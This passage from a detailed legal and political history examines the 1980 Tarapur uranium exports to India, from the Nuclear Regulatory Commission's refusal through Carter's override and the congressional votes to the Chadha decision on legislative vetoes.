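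Bickwit's other strong argument was about South Africa. In 1975 an exporter had applied to send high-enriched uranium there, and by 1980 the executive branch still had not given its judgment. If the planned shipping date was decisive, the department could recommend that export in 1985 and South Africa would still be exempt. Michel answered that the NRC could reject such a case as a highly unusual proposal. Bickwit replied that the Senate committee had meant proposals intended to evade the law, and that nobody in 1975 could have intended to evade a law passed in 1978.

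Bickwit also explained the verbs. Section 128 is an instruction to an agency deciding on a licence. By then the application has been filed, but the export has not happened and depends on the decision, so "would occur" is the natural wording.

The department's best remaining argument was fairness. Michel cited a general rule that statutory time limits should not let an official's delay harm private rights or public interests, and the delay here was entirely the American government's. Bickwit had considered a remedy of this kind under a doctrine called *nunc pro tunc* ("now for then"), by which the Commission might have issued the licences as if on 9 March 1980, the day before the deadline. He thought this could be proper where a bureaucratic error had caused an injustice, but he saw no error here, because the executive branch had spent months negotiating with India over full-scope safeguards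 before it decided to send its views.

The Commission had the better reading, though the question was closer than Bickwit claimed. The Senate committee had explained the extra six months as an allowance for cases where "the actual shipping process is a lengthy one", which suggests that it was thinking of when shipments actually left. The NRC's lawyers were less united than the commissioners. In March 1980 another legal office in the agency had studied the same provision for an export to Spain and called the matter "an extremely close question". That office concluded that the Commission could lawfully go either way, although it thought there probably was a deadline.

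Michel noted that the dispute did not affect Carter's power to override the Commission, because the President's test does not include the licensing criteria. But it did affect what an override would mean for later cases. If the two loads fell within the grace period, they were among the last that India could receive without full-scope safeguards. If they did not, Carter would be making the first exception to the NNPA's central rule, and other countries could ask for exceptions too. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher assured the senators that the administration would not treat the shipments as a precedent for applications filed after the September deadline. Consistent with that assurance, the executive branch recommended against the 1981 application, having concluded, according to the NRC, that the necessary determinations could not be made.

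### Doubts about India's assurances

The dates could not settle the whole case, because Section 128 does not cover reactor parts. The Commission refused the five parts applications under Section 109 and found that the fuel also failed Section 127. It based both findings on "unique features" of the 1963 agreement, meaning the link between American supply and Indian obligations. Gilinsky and Bradford had been making this argument since 1978. Now that the law required a cutoff, the three members who had voted for the 1979 licence accepted that the assurances were in doubt.

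Ahearne's change of position followed from the 1979 opinion, in which Ahearne had written that a lack of progress towards American non-proliferation goals would count in favour of denial. By May 1980 Desai was out of office and there had been no progress on full-scope safeguards. Ahearne also quoted the State Department's own letter of 7 May, according to which Indira Gandhi, the prime minister again, "has not ruled out" what she called peaceful nuclear experiments. The same reasoning that had supported a licence under Desai now led to a refusal. Ahearne also rejected the department's reading of the March deadline.

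This was consistent and fitted Bickwit's advice that the Commission could decline if events had made compliance less likely. But it made a finding about fuel for one power station depend partly on who governed India and what they said about explosions elsewhere. That is close to judging foreign policy, which Ahearne told the senators was not an appropriate role for the NRC.

Hendrie was uneasy about withholding the parts but concluded that "the law is the law." In the closed meeting, he said he had rejected the argument about the agreement the last time and wondered why it now appealed to him. His answer was that the deadline had passed. He still thought it rather mean to sell India a reactor and then withhold spares that might help it run the reactor safely, and a staff member said the parts were probably more urgent for safety than the fuel.

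His explanation also shows that the Commission's two grounds were closely connected. India had not changed its reading of the 1963 agreement, but the American deadline had made a halt in supply more likely, which made the Indian assurances less reliable. For Hendrie, at least, the refusal of the parts depended on the Commission's view of the deadline for fuel.

### Agreement on the law, disagreement on the policy

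The five members agreed that they could not issue the licences, but disagreed on whether the fuel should be exported. Kennedy wrote that the statute left the Commission no choice, and that he would support an override. He disliked the whole procedure because, he argued, foreign governments would not know who spoke for the United States if the Secretary of State recommended an export, an independent agency declined to license it and the President then reversed the agency.

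At the Senate hearings, Senator Charles Percy asked the other commissioners what they would have done if the final decision had been theirs and they had to weigh all national interests. Hendrie would have approved the exports, mainly to preserve good relations with a major democracy and ensure that American views on non-proliferation still got a hearing. Gilinsky would have withheld them, and Bradford had joined his statement that the United States should stick with the Act. Ahearne declined to answer and remarked that foreign policy was not "the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's bag".

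| Commissioner | Findings in April 1978 | Findings in March 1979 | Findings in May 1980 | Should the 1980 exports go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilinsky | Not met | Not met | Not met | No |
| Bradford | Not met | Not met | Not met | No |
| Hendrie | Met | Met | Not met | Yes |
| Kennedy | Met | Met | Not met (absent, recorded as in favour of the order) | Yes |
| Ahearne | Not yet a member | Met | Not met | Declined to say |

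The Commission refused the fuel unanimously, but on policy its members were divided two against two, with the fifth silent. The refusal therefore did not mean that all five experts advised against the shipment.

The commissioners also avoided a finding that would have come close to such advice. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's closed meeting, Bickwit reminded them that they could judge whether the exports would be inimical to the common defense and security. A finding that they would be was a separate ground for referral, and it would have directly contradicted any later statement by Carter that withholding the fuel would endanger that security. Ahearne thought the finding unnecessary because the other criteria were enough to decide the case. Hendrie suspected that leaving the matter alone would help the President, and he wanted to pass the applications on "without prejudice" to whatever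 Carter might do.

Gilinsky's separate opinion was less accommodating. It quoted a State Department statement, issued a week before the vote, that the President was prepared to authorize the export if the NRC did not act favourably. Gilinsky thought the department had committed the administration to ignoring the Commission's reading of Section 128 before knowing what that reading was. He also maintained that the fuel could be exported only if Carter formally waived the full-scope safeguards condition. Bickwit, however, had advised in the closed meeting that once the Commission had referred the case, Carter could treat full-scope safeguards like any other unmet criterion and make a single determination covering them all.

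Carter might not have needed to override the Commission if he had waived the condition before it voted. When Glenn asked the commissioners what would have happened in that case, Gilinsky said the fuel would still have failed Section 127. Hendrie thought the result could well have been different, in which case the exports would have gone ahead under ordinary licences. Ahearne said the Commission would have been back in much the same position as in 1979. If Hendrie, Ahearne and Kennedy had again found the remaining criteria met, the Commission would have approved the fuel by 3–2. But an early waiver would have required Carter to concede that the condition applied to India, which the State Department was determined to deny.

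## The President's finding and Carter's reasons for the override

After the Commission referred the Tarapur applications to him, Carter could approve the exports under Section 126 if he determined that withholding them would seriously damage American non-proliferation objectives or "otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security". He did not have to decide whether the Commission had read the law correctly. He made the determination on 19 June 1980 and sent Congress his reasons with the executive order.

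### The President's test

The Commission examines the buyer's promises and the safeguards on its plants, while the President has to predict what would happen if the United States refused. They can reach opposite decisions on the same shipment and both be right, because the buyer's assurances may be inadequate and a refusal may still make matters worse. Carter (1980) relied on this difference in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, writing that the licensing criteria "are not the same as the export criteria" he had to apply.

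The President's test is also one-sided, because it requires a finding only that withholding the export would do serious harm, not that the export is safe or that its benefits outweigh its risks. The President can weigh benefits against risks afterwards, when deciding whether to use the power.

The first half of the test keeps the President to the purpose of the Act, since the harm must be to non-proliferation. The second half, through the word "otherwise", covers every other way in which a refusal could endanger American security. Suppose a country with poor safeguards let the United States use a naval base and threatened to close it unless the fuel arrived. Losing the base would have nothing to do with the spread of nuclear weapons, but a President could cite it as a reason for an override.

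The wording sets some limits. The harm must be to security, so lost sales would not be enough, and the President must find that a refusal "would" cause it. But Section 126 prescribes no standard of evidence, and it assigns review of the determination to Congress, not the Commission. Carter's explanation was looser than the statute. His formal determination claimed both kinds of harm, but he also wrote that failure to supply the fuel "could seriously jeopardize other important U.S. interests", which would cover almost any foreign policy aim.

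Senator Alan Cranston of California, who opposed the export, thought Congress had set out to prevent this. At the hearings printed by the U.S. Senate (1980), he blamed the spread of nuclear weapons partly on a habit of using nuclear exports as "carrots" to improve relations with particular countries. He argued that Congress had written fixed criteria to put long-term security before such passing interests. He described the criteria fairly, but the same Congress had also written the second half of the President's test, which lets good relations with one country justify an export if the President regards them as a matter of security. Even Henry Rowen, who gave some of the sharpest testimony against the shipment, said it was wise to have given the President an override.

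### The order of April 1978

Carter's first order, Executive Order 12055, covered 7,638 kilograms of fuel, and he defended it on non-proliferation grounds alone. In the message published by The American Presidency Project, he wrote that he had the "highest confidence" that India would use the fuel only at Tarapur and not for any explosive or military purpose. He argued that refusing the export would seriously undermine American efforts to persuade India to accept full-scope safeguards. Congress had allowed time for those efforts, he wrote, and the United States should not spoil them by failing to meet an existing commitment that mattered to India's power supply.

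Carter was asking Congress to accept one more shipment to give the two governments time to find a way to meet both India's need for fuel and the American need for full-scope safeguards. By June 1980 the period had run out and they had not found one.

### The order of June 1980

The second order was much larger. It authorized the replacement parts and 39,718 kilograms of fuel in two loads. Carter gave no separate reasons for the parts.

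Carter also no longer expressed confidence in India. He wrote that its failure to accept full-scope safeguards and to rule out further nuclear explosions seriously concerned him. The fuel, which in 1978 was supposed to help persuade India to accept the safeguards, was in 1980 supposed to help "maintain a dialogue" in which the two governments would try to narrow their differences.

He gave four reasons for the exports:

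- They would keep that dialogue going.
- They would avoid the risk that India would claim the United States had broken the 1963 agreement, and so freed India to reprocess the fuel it already had.
- They would preserve safeguards and other American controls on that fuel.
- They would strengthen ties with India after the crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

### Whether the fuel bought any influence

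In its fact sheet, the State Department conceded that continued talks might not reconcile the two governments, but maintained that a cut-off would rule out progress altogether. It added that India would be able to export significant nuclear technology within ten to fifteen years, and that the United States had an interest in India's conduct as a supplier. Gerard Smith, Carter's special representative on non-proliferation, hoped India and Pakistan would reach an arrangement to restrain both their programmes, and thought a cut-off would end American influence over such an arrangement.

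The senators had heard this kind of argument before. Abraham Ribicoff, chairman of the Governmental Affairs Committee, said two earlier concessions had produced no progress. The United States had not protested when American heavy water was used for the 1974 explosion, and it had continued to ship fuel in March 1979. India, he said, had since broken off talks on full-scope safeguards. Rowen doubted that the United States had ever had much leverage over India's nuclear programme. He said it had not used whatever leverage it might have had, so there was little to lose.

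Washington also had more than fuel to offer India. Cranston counted $388 million in development grants and loans since 1977 and more than $500 million in food aid, and Carter was proposing to sell India 3,700 anti-tank missiles. A refusal might well have soured the nuclear talks, but the department did not adequately support its claim that a refusal would make them impossible. Even if true, that claim would have justified any later shipment equally well, however little the talks achieved.

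### The used fuel as a hostage

Carter's second and third reasons, the core of his case, concerned the fuel already in India. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher described what India might do if it considered itself released from the agreement. It might reprocess the used fuel and burn the plutonium in the Tarapur reactors, which would encourage other countries to see plutonium as a way to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. It might also withdraw the fuel from international safeguards, or disregard the American vetoes over other uses of the fuel and over its transfer to another country. According to the State Department, no country had ever withdrawn from IAEA safeguards, and Smith said the best authority in the agency had told him that a withdrawal would be a "very bad body-blow" to the whole system.

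Rowen described the same facts as blackmail, in which India held the plutonium in the used fuel hostage and threatened to do as it liked with it unless the United States sent more fuel. Rowen allowed that giving in to blackmail is sometimes rational, although it makes a poor general rule. But here each shipment would add to the plutonium India held. If the United States kept supplying fuel until the agreement ran out in 1993, India would have about two tons of plutonium and, on its own interpretation, no further obligations.

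Commissioner Victor Gilinsky made a similar argument. If fear about a ton of plutonium was a good reason to ship fuel in 1980, he argued, fear about two tons would be a better one later. He thought Congress was "probably" considering a permanent exemption for India rather than just two shipments. He also asked whether the United States would dare to stop shipping fuel even after a second Indian explosion, when the threat that India would use American material in bombs would seem greater still.

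Christopher answered that the shipments would preserve India's obligations for at least another year or two, giving the administration time for further talks. Commissioner Joseph Hendrie argued that approving these loads would not commit the United States to later ones, because it could judge each application by American interests at the time. That is true in principle, but the danger Christopher described would be at least as great when the next application arrived, so an administration that found it decisive in 1980 would need a new reason to refuse.

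It is harder to say how likely India was to carry out the threat. Rowen was "rather doubtful" that it would seize the fuel, because doing so would badly damage its relations with the United States. Hendrie thought a cut-off would increase the pressure to reprocess, but expected India to use the plutonium in reactors, not in explosives. If they were right, the danger fell short of a hundred bombs, but a breakdown of safeguards at Tarapur would still have been serious.

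Rowen proposed making the return of the used fuel a condition of new supplies, so that India could no longer use it as leverage. In exchange, Washington could write off part of the debt for building Tarapur. India had borrowed $72 million for forty years at 0.75 per cent interest and had repaid only $11 million. Smith had seen estimates that taking the fuel back would cost $50 million to $100 million, and no American state was keen to store it. He also said that India would not discuss the idea until it knew whether the United States would honour the contract. Another shipment would add to the stock of used fuel that had caused the problem. Rowen's plan at least dealt with that stock, but the administration would have needed somewhere to put 200 tons of it.

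### How soon Tarapur needed the fuel

Carter did not discuss in his message how soon the station would run short of fuel, although much of the argument about a broken promise depended on it. Senator John Glenn pointed out that the 1963 agreement did not oblige the United States to fill every order on request. It covered the fuel needed to load the station and any more that was necessary, "in the opinion of the parties", for "efficient and continuous operation". Glenn argued that if India already had enough fuel, it could not call a delay a breach.

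Gilinsky understood that India had enough fuel to run the reactors until the beginning of 1983, and that the two new loads would last until about 1985. The NRC's staff had also estimated that the existing fuel would last about as long as Gilinsky thought. In January 1980 they calculated that the first new load could leave by air as late as February 1982 and still reach the reactors in time.

The State Department held instead that the obligation included keeping the Hyderabad plant, which made the fuel assemblies, in normal operation. By this standard, the NRC's staff put the latest date for the first load at August 1980, eighteen months earlier. Smith told the senators that without new uranium the plant would have to shut down in a couple of months, at considerable cost to India. He also thought that even with both loads the reactors could run only until about 1983.

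The agreement mentions the power station and not the factory, which favours Glenn. But the estimates of India's stocks made its position look more comfortable than it was, since the fuel would last until 1983 partly because India was already rationing it. The staff assumed that each refuelling would take 60 new assemblies, although the reactors needed 85 to run at their best. According to the State Department, India was loading fewer largely because it could not count on American deliveries, and had cut the station's output to about 70 per cent of its design level as a result. At 85 assemblies per refuelling, the same stock would have covered only about seven-tenths as many refuellings as the staff estimated.

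None of this made the second load urgent. John Ahearne, the Commission's chairman, said even the Hyderabad plant would not need it until about September 1981, and Hendrie thought India could hardly complain of a broken supply if the first load had arrived. Carter could therefore have sent the first load to keep the plant running and held back the second.

Glenn wanted to delay both shipments. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty were to meet in August, and congressional auditors were preparing a study of how well the NNPA was working. A pause would let Congress see the results before it made an exception to the law. Rowen agreed that there was no sense in "biting bullets prematurely". Christopher replied that without a decision during that Congress, India would probably make other arrangements and treat itself as free of the agreement. Christopher's argument was a reason to decide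 promptly about the first shipment, but a much weaker reason to send both.

### The reputation of a reliable supplier

The administration also argued that a refusal would worry America's other customers. Christopher said that the growing number of countries turning from oil to nuclear power needed to know that the United States would keep its contracts, and that a refusal would increase the doubts of its European allies. The fact sheet added that countries that could not rely on American fuel would have more reason to build their own enrichment and reprocessing plants. That would leave the United States with less control over nuclear technology than it had as their supplier.

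Rowen had discussed the question with European and Japanese officials over the years and had formed the opposite impression. Apart from France, their countries had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the officials saw a difference between their position and India's. More than one had told him that the shipments to India made American policy look unserious. Neither he nor Christopher named a government, so the senators had only the two men's reports of private conversations to rely on.

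The argument also had a problem, because a supplier's reliability can mean either delivering what it has promised or applying its published conditions, and after March 1980 the United States could not do both for India. To avoid this conflict, the administration maintained that its conditions did not yet apply to these loads.

### India, Pakistan and the Soviet Union

Carter's last reason depended most on the second half of the test. He wrote that insecurity in the region had greatly increased and that the United States should strengthen relations with states that could help check Soviet expansion. Christopher told the senators that Indira Gandhi's government had moved from an uncritical view of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to calling for a prompt withdrawal, and had sent two envoys to Pakistan to discuss regional problems. He said many Indians saw Tarapur as a measure of how much Washington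 valued the relationship. Moscow had just sold India $1.6 billion of arms on generous terms and, according to the fact sheet, had already offered to supply Tarapur if the United States did not.

Rowen could not see what the United States would get in return. He said Gandhi alternated between deploring the invasion and dismissing it as not much of a threat, and suggested sarcastically that perhaps the administration wanted her to deplore it more often. Cranston expected much larger considerations than a fuel contract to determine India's policy towards Moscow. The improvement that Christopher described does not settle whether the fuel influenced India, because India changed its position while the fuel was still waiting for approval. It may have done so partly in the hope of getting the fuel, but it may equally have been reacting to Soviet troops in Afghanistan.

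Both critics also worried about Pakistan, which had its own bomb programme and feared India at least as much as it feared the Soviet Union. Christopher did not expect Pakistan to be pleased, but thought it would continue its programme whatever Carter decided. Under questioning, Rowen largely agreed and said his written statement had perhaps given the point too much weight.

Rowen thought that Soviet fuel might even be an improvement, because the Soviet Union generally made its customers return their used fuel, at least those "within easy bombing range". For Christopher, it would mean that India's main arms supplier had become its energy supplier too. Soviet supply could therefore help non-proliferation but harm American security in the region, and a President who relied on the security half of the test could give the regional harm priority.

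### The claim to have set no precedent

Carter wrote that he regarded both loads as falling within the grace period, and that his order therefore "does not constitute a precedent" for an exception to full-scope safeguards. He did not need to address the grace period to override the Commission. By doing so, he in effect restored, as the administration's position, the reading of the law that all five commissioners had rejected.

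For other countries the claim was fairly plausible. Christopher said that very few cases were comparable. Brazil already had full-scope safeguards in practice, and he thought Spain and Argentina were moving towards them. The United States had told South Africa that it would get no fuel until it accepted full-scope safeguards and the obligations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hendrie added that only the Indian agreement tied the buyer's obligations to continued American supply. Ahearne was less reassured, and said South Africa could make the same case about delay, since its application had been waiting even longer.

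The claim was weakest for India itself. Senator Frank Church of Idaho, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told Christopher that the administration could give the same reasons the next year or the year after. Christopher agreed. He promised not to argue that any later application fell within the grace period, but he would not rule out further supply and pointed out that the President could still waive the safeguards condition. The grace period limited only the legal argument for the exports, so all four of Carter's policy reasons would still be available when India next applied.

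Glenn said that if the shipment had to go ahead for geopolitical reasons, Congress should at least consider rewriting the NNPA to show that the United States now decided case by case. He thought this would be more honest than pretending to have a strong policy, which he considered the only thing worse than having none.

### An override announced in advance

The administration announced on 7 May, before the Commission voted, that it meant to approve the fuel. Two days later Louis Nosenzo, the State Department official who had signed the recommendations to the Commission, said in a press correction that Carter was prepared to override a refusal. Gilinsky quoted this statement in his opinion, which was attached to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's order. He inferred that the department had first assured Carter that the safeguards condition did not apply, and that Carter had relied on this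 when he allowed officials to comment in public.

Such a notice can make it easier for a licensing body to refuse. The commissioners knew they could apply the law strictly without stopping the fuel or taking the blame for a quarrel with India. Senator Charles Percy observed that most of those involved in the procedure could decide from their own standpoint because someone else had the ultimate responsibility. There is no sign that the notice won the administration any votes, since even Hendrie and Richard Kennedy, who wanted the exports to go ahead, agreed that the Commission could not license them.

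The President's advance notice of an override may have done harm in other ways. A department that already has such a promise has little need to persuade the licensor, and the State Department gave the Commission one sentence of legal argument. The commissioners had some reason to avoid a needless clash with a decision they knew was coming, and they left aside the question of whether the exports would harm American security. A licensor whose members feared for their jobs or their budget could also take such a notice as a warning.

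The notice also came too early for the Commission's reasons to influence the President's first decision, though they did cause second thoughts. In late May, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1980) that editorial and foreign reactions had been strongly negative, and that the unanimous refusal would almost certainly make it harder to win over Congress. Representative Jonathan Bingham of New York had sent word that he would introduce a resolution of disapproval if Carter overrode the Commission. Bingham suggested approving only the earlier load, or at least sending the two loads to Congress separately, because the House would very likely reject them together. Carter wrote in the margin, "I'm also concerned about the wisdom of the earlier decision," presumably meaning the decision to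 export the fuel.

In early June, officials disclosed that the administration was reviewing that decision. Carter nevertheless sent Congress a single order covering both loads. According to a New York Times report that the U.S. Senate printed with its hearings, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie and other aides had advised him to go ahead, mainly because the United States had already told India it would send the fuel. Carter did not give that reason in his message to Congress.

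## Congress's power to disapprove, before and after the Chadha decision

The Tarapur fuel could not leave under Carter's June 1980 order until Congress had had sixty days to block the export by concurrent resolution. Such a resolution needs a simple majority in both houses and does not go to the President for signature. Members of Congress were already discussing this procedure five days after the Commission's refusal, and a statement in the Congressional Record (1980) that day called the case the first major licence dispute under the NNPA.

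### How one house could save an export

The President's order stood if either house rejected the resolution or did not vote on it within the sixty days. A President who lost badly in the House therefore still needed only half the votes cast in the Senate, since a tied vote defeats a resolution.

Opponents of an export had some protection against a committee that failed to act. Under the review procedures, which the House of Representatives reprints in its current manual, a committee that missed its 45-day deadline lost control of the matter, and members then had five days to introduce a resolution themselves.

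In *The Return of Humpty-Dumpty*, an article on foreign relations law, Franck and Bob (1985) group this veto with a small number of others that let Congress settle a disagreement between the President and another official or agency. In trade cases, for example, Congress could choose between the President and the International Trade Commission. In nuclear export cases, the President prevailed over the NRC unless both houses of Congress acted to uphold the Commission.

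### The House vote of July 1978

In July 1978, the House considered a resolution to disapprove Carter's first override, which he had issued that April. Richard Ottinger, a New York Democrat, sponsored the resolution, and the House rejected it on 12 July by 227 votes to 181 (Voteview, *95th Congress > House > Vote 1172*, 1978). That rejection was enough to let the export proceed, regardless of the Senate's position.

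The administration had argued that a refusal would endanger its talks with India on safeguards, according to *Uranium Export to India* (1978), a scorecard of congressional votes by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. This was a reasonable argument to make to the House that summer, because the grace period for full-scope safeguards had twenty months left and the Commission had split evenly.

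### Promises about the second load

In June 1980 the State Department expected to lose the vote on the exports in the House but win it in the Senate. Muskie (1980) reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* that Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher had consulted eight senators and found them more positive than he had anticipated. Henry Jackson was outspoken in favour of the exports. Charles Percy, an author of the NNPA, was ambivalent but thought blocking them would be bad for the United States in South Asia. Even John Glenn said he was "torn two ways".

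By September Glenn was leading the opposition. At his urging, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 8–7 on 10 September to recommend disapproval, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate* reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also voted against the export. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie had lobbied both committees hard.

The chairman of the Senate committee, Frank Church, was meanwhile bargaining over the second load of fuel. In a letter of 9 September, which the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* (1980) summarizes, Church asked Muskie for three written assurances:

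- The administration would not authorize the second shipment until Tarapur required it.
- It would consult Congress before letting that shipment go.
- It would not permit the shipment if India exploded another nuclear device.

Muskie agreed to all three the next day, and Church read the letters into the record at the committee's session. The letters did not win the committee vote, but the State Department decided to base its case to the full Senate on them.

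Carter's order covered both fuel loads although only the first was pressing, so Congress would have no separate vote on the second. To address this weakness, Muskie promised to consult Congress. This restored a little of what Congress had lost, but it gave Congress no power to refuse the shipment.

The executive order also omitted the promises. In October, nine days after the Senate vote, Carter signed a memorandum on the terms of exports under an override. It gave the administration a legal way to hold back the second load, and Muskie's letter probably explains at least part of why the administration needed one.

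The White House also promised more broadly that it would permit no further sales unless India accepted full-scope safeguards, according to an Associated Press report in The Michigan Daily, *India to receive uranium* (1980). By making this promise in September, the administration gave up much of the freedom it had defended in June, when Christopher refused to rule out further supply.

### The House and Senate votes of September 1980

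On 18 September the House voted to disapprove the export, almost certainly by 298–98. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's documentary history gives that count, as do newspaper reports and a Senate statement from the following week. The League of Conservation Voters' scorecard, *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), gives 299–98 in one place and 298–97 in its description of the vote.

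Support for disapproval had risen from 44 per cent of those voting in 1978 to 75 per cent. The election in between must have caused some of the change, but new members alone can't account for 117 more votes. The law's grace period had also ended, and this time Carter was overriding a unanimous Commission.

Both houses have to adopt the same concurrent resolution, which raised a technical question about what the House had passed. Representative Jonathan Bingham's resolution, as Voteview lists it, named only one licence application, and the Senate later voted on a House resolution with a different number. The State Department told its embassy that the House's action on 18 September had made its text match the Senate's, so a Senate vote for disapproval would complete the process.

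The Senate debated the resolution for more than seven hours on 24 September and then defeated it by 48 votes to 46. Six senators did not vote, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980). Carter had telephoned several senators from Air Force One while campaigning for re-election. The New York Times, which the Office of the Historian quotes, put the number of wavering senators at more than twenty.

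It is hard to say which senators switched. The Office of the Historian does not name the waverers or show that any of them had promised a vote to the other side. Among the leaders, Church's shift is the best documented. In June he had challenged Christopher about later shipments, and in September, with Muskie's letter in hand, he led Carter's supporters on the floor. Glenn went from undecided to leader of the opposition. Neither case proves that lobbying changed a vote, though the margin was so narrow that changing very few votes would have been enough to decide the outcome.

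Both sides of the Senate vote were bipartisan, so party explains little of the result. The Christian Science Monitor counted 31 Democrats and 17 Republicans for Carter, and 24 Democrats and 22 Republicans against. The liberal Edward Kennedy and the conservative Jesse Helms both voted to block the fuel. In a statement after the vote, *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), the White House praised the Senate's "display of bipartisanship".

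The Commission's refusal gave opponents a strong argument, but some of them overstated it. The commissioners had taken care to decide only that they could not make the legal findings, and two of them wanted the shipment to go ahead. Yet Dole (1980), in *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India Would Undercut Our Nonproliferation Commitment*, said Carter had overruled a unanimous decision that the shipment "would violate U.S. interests by breaking the Nonproliferation Act". Abraham Ribicoff was more accurate when he told the Senate that the NRC had been right that the licences were illegal.

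If one senator had switched sides, the vote would have tied 47–47 and the export would still have gone ahead. Two switches would have stopped it, as would three more votes for disapproval from the six absent senators. Time's *Carter Pulls One Out* listed Carter's earlier defeats in the Commission, both committees and the full House. He could still ship the fuel because the law required both the House and the Senate to disapprove the export to block it.

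### Carter's reservation about the veto

Carter had never accepted that a concurrent resolution could bind him. In December 1977 he signed the law that contains the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which Congress could end some emergency measures by concurrent resolution. In *Presidential War Powers Bill Statement on Signing H.R. 7738*, he said he would treat the provision as requiring only that he "notify and wait". He objected that the Constitution requires Congress to present any action with the force of law to the President, who can sign or veto it.

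Carter raised the same objection to the NNPA. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Statement on Signing H.R. 8638 Into Law*, Carter (1978) wrote that he still had reservations about the Act's numerous concurrent-resolution provisions but was signing it because it was important. He added that signing did not mean he agreed that Congress could overturn executive actions through procedures outside the Constitution.

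Carter used that sentence to put on record that he was not consenting to such vetoes by signing the law that created them. One old defence of such vetoes was that a President's signature amounted to consent. Attorney General Caleb Cushing had suggested this in 1854, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026).

If two more senators had voted for disapproval in 1980, Carter could still have shipped the fuel and left the courts to decide whether the disapproval was binding. The Department of Education had done something similar that June when, as Franck and Bob note, it treated four regulations as final and effective although Congress had vetoed them. But Carter and Muskie worked hard to win the Senate vote, and the State Department described the vote to India as part of the procedures the law required. They acted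 as if a defeat would stop the export. Defying both houses six weeks before an election would have hurt Carter far more than ignoring a veto of education rules.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 1983

The constitutional question reached the Supreme Court through an immigration case. Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States as a student in 1966 and stayed after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because he had good character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. The law let either house of Congress reverse such a suspension, and in 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people. The immigration service then ordered him deported, solely to carry out the House's veto. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Court held on 23 June 1983 that the veto was unconstitutional.

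Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of the nine justices. He began with the Constitution's two requirements for making law, that both houses pass a measure and that they present it to the President. The Supreme Court called this "a single, finely wrought and exhaustively considered, procedure". Burger concluded that the House had in effect made law, because its vote changed the legal rights of a person outside Congress, and that it had met neither requirement.

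Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result on a narrower ground, that Congress had acted as a court in an individual's case. Justice Byron White dissented. He thought the decision left Congress with two bad options, either trying to write laws detailed enough for every circumstance or handing its power to the executive branch.

The veto in Section 126 required both houses to agree, whereas the one in *Chadha* required only one. It therefore met the Court's requirement that both houses act, but still failed the requirement that their action be presented to the President. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Court removed most of the doubt about two-house vetoes by affirming, without a full opinion, a lower court's decision against a two-house veto over Federal Trade Commission rules. Like Section 126, that law used a concurrent resolution.

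The Court has not ruled on the Section 126 veto, but the veto would almost certainly fail under the reasoning of the two 1983 decisions. The best argument for treating it differently is that Congress was leaving the Commission's refusal in place, not making a new decision, and that the exporter had no right to ship until the sixty days had passed. But the House did something very similar to Chadha when it restored a deportation that the Attorney General had suspended. Under Section 126, too, the export could go ahead if Congress did nothing, and a concurrent resolution would take that permission away.

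### What Congress repaired and what it left

The Chadha decision affected hundreds of laws. In a White House memorandum titled *INS v. Chadha*, written eight days after the ruling, Hauser (1983) described a working group that was already checking what the administration sent to Congress, to keep it consistent with the ruling and to give warning of disputes.

Members of Congress could still object to particular nuclear exports. In August 1983 nine senators, including Glenn and Helms, introduced a resolution on exports of reactor components, printed in the Congressional Record as *Senate Resolution 198* (1983). A resolution of one house could embarrass a President, but even before *Chadha* it could not have stopped an export under Section 126.

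After *Chadha*, Congress usually replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which goes to the President and becomes law if he signs it or if two-thirds of each house override his veto. Congress made this change in 1985 for agreements for cooperation, which set the terms of nuclear trade with another country. Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act, which cuts off exports to countries that break certain rules, now also provides for a joint resolution. Congress did not change Section 126's override or Section 128's waiver of full-scope safeguards, which both still contain the words "concurrent resolution". The House of Representatives' manual adds a note to each that readers should take account of *Chadha*.

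The 1985 change also set different rules for ordinary agreements and for those that the President exempts from one of the standard requirements. An ordinary agreement takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it, while an exempted one takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Under the law at the time, the nuclear cooperation with India that the Bush administration proposed would have needed a joint resolution of approval (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Congress approved an agreement with India by statute in 2008.

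| Form of review | What it takes to stop the President | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent resolution of disapproval (Sections 126 and 128, as written) | A majority in both houses | The President's decision stands |
| Joint resolution of disapproval (ordinary cooperation agreements) | A majority in both houses and the President's signature, or two-thirds in both houses | The President's decision stands |
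| Joint resolution of approval (exempted cooperation agreements) | A majority against, or no vote, in either house | The President's decision fails |

*Chadha* allows joint resolutions of approval and of disapproval. Under a rule of approval, the President needs the consent of both houses, so the 298–98 vote in the House would have been enough to stop the Tarapur fuel. Under a rule of disapproval, Congress usually has to override a veto to stop an export that the President has already authorized.

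Some legislative vetoes still have a practical effect. The Congressional Research Service cites a survey that found nearly 1,000 new ones enacted between *Chadha* and the end of 2013, and notes that agencies may comply to stay on good terms with the committees that fund them. A concurrent resolution against an override would similarly show a President that both houses opposed it. No court would enforce the resolution, but a President who needed Congress for other things might give way.

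The legislative veto in Section 126 could also regain its force if the Court overruled *Chadha*. Postell (2026) argues that the Court should do so if it will not revive limits on how much lawmaking power Congress may hand to agencies. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026) argues for the veto's return by citing emergency powers, where presidents kept their authority after the decision but Congress lost its means of ending it. For now, anyone designing a similar override has to assume that *Chadha* stands.

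### Whether the override survives without the veto

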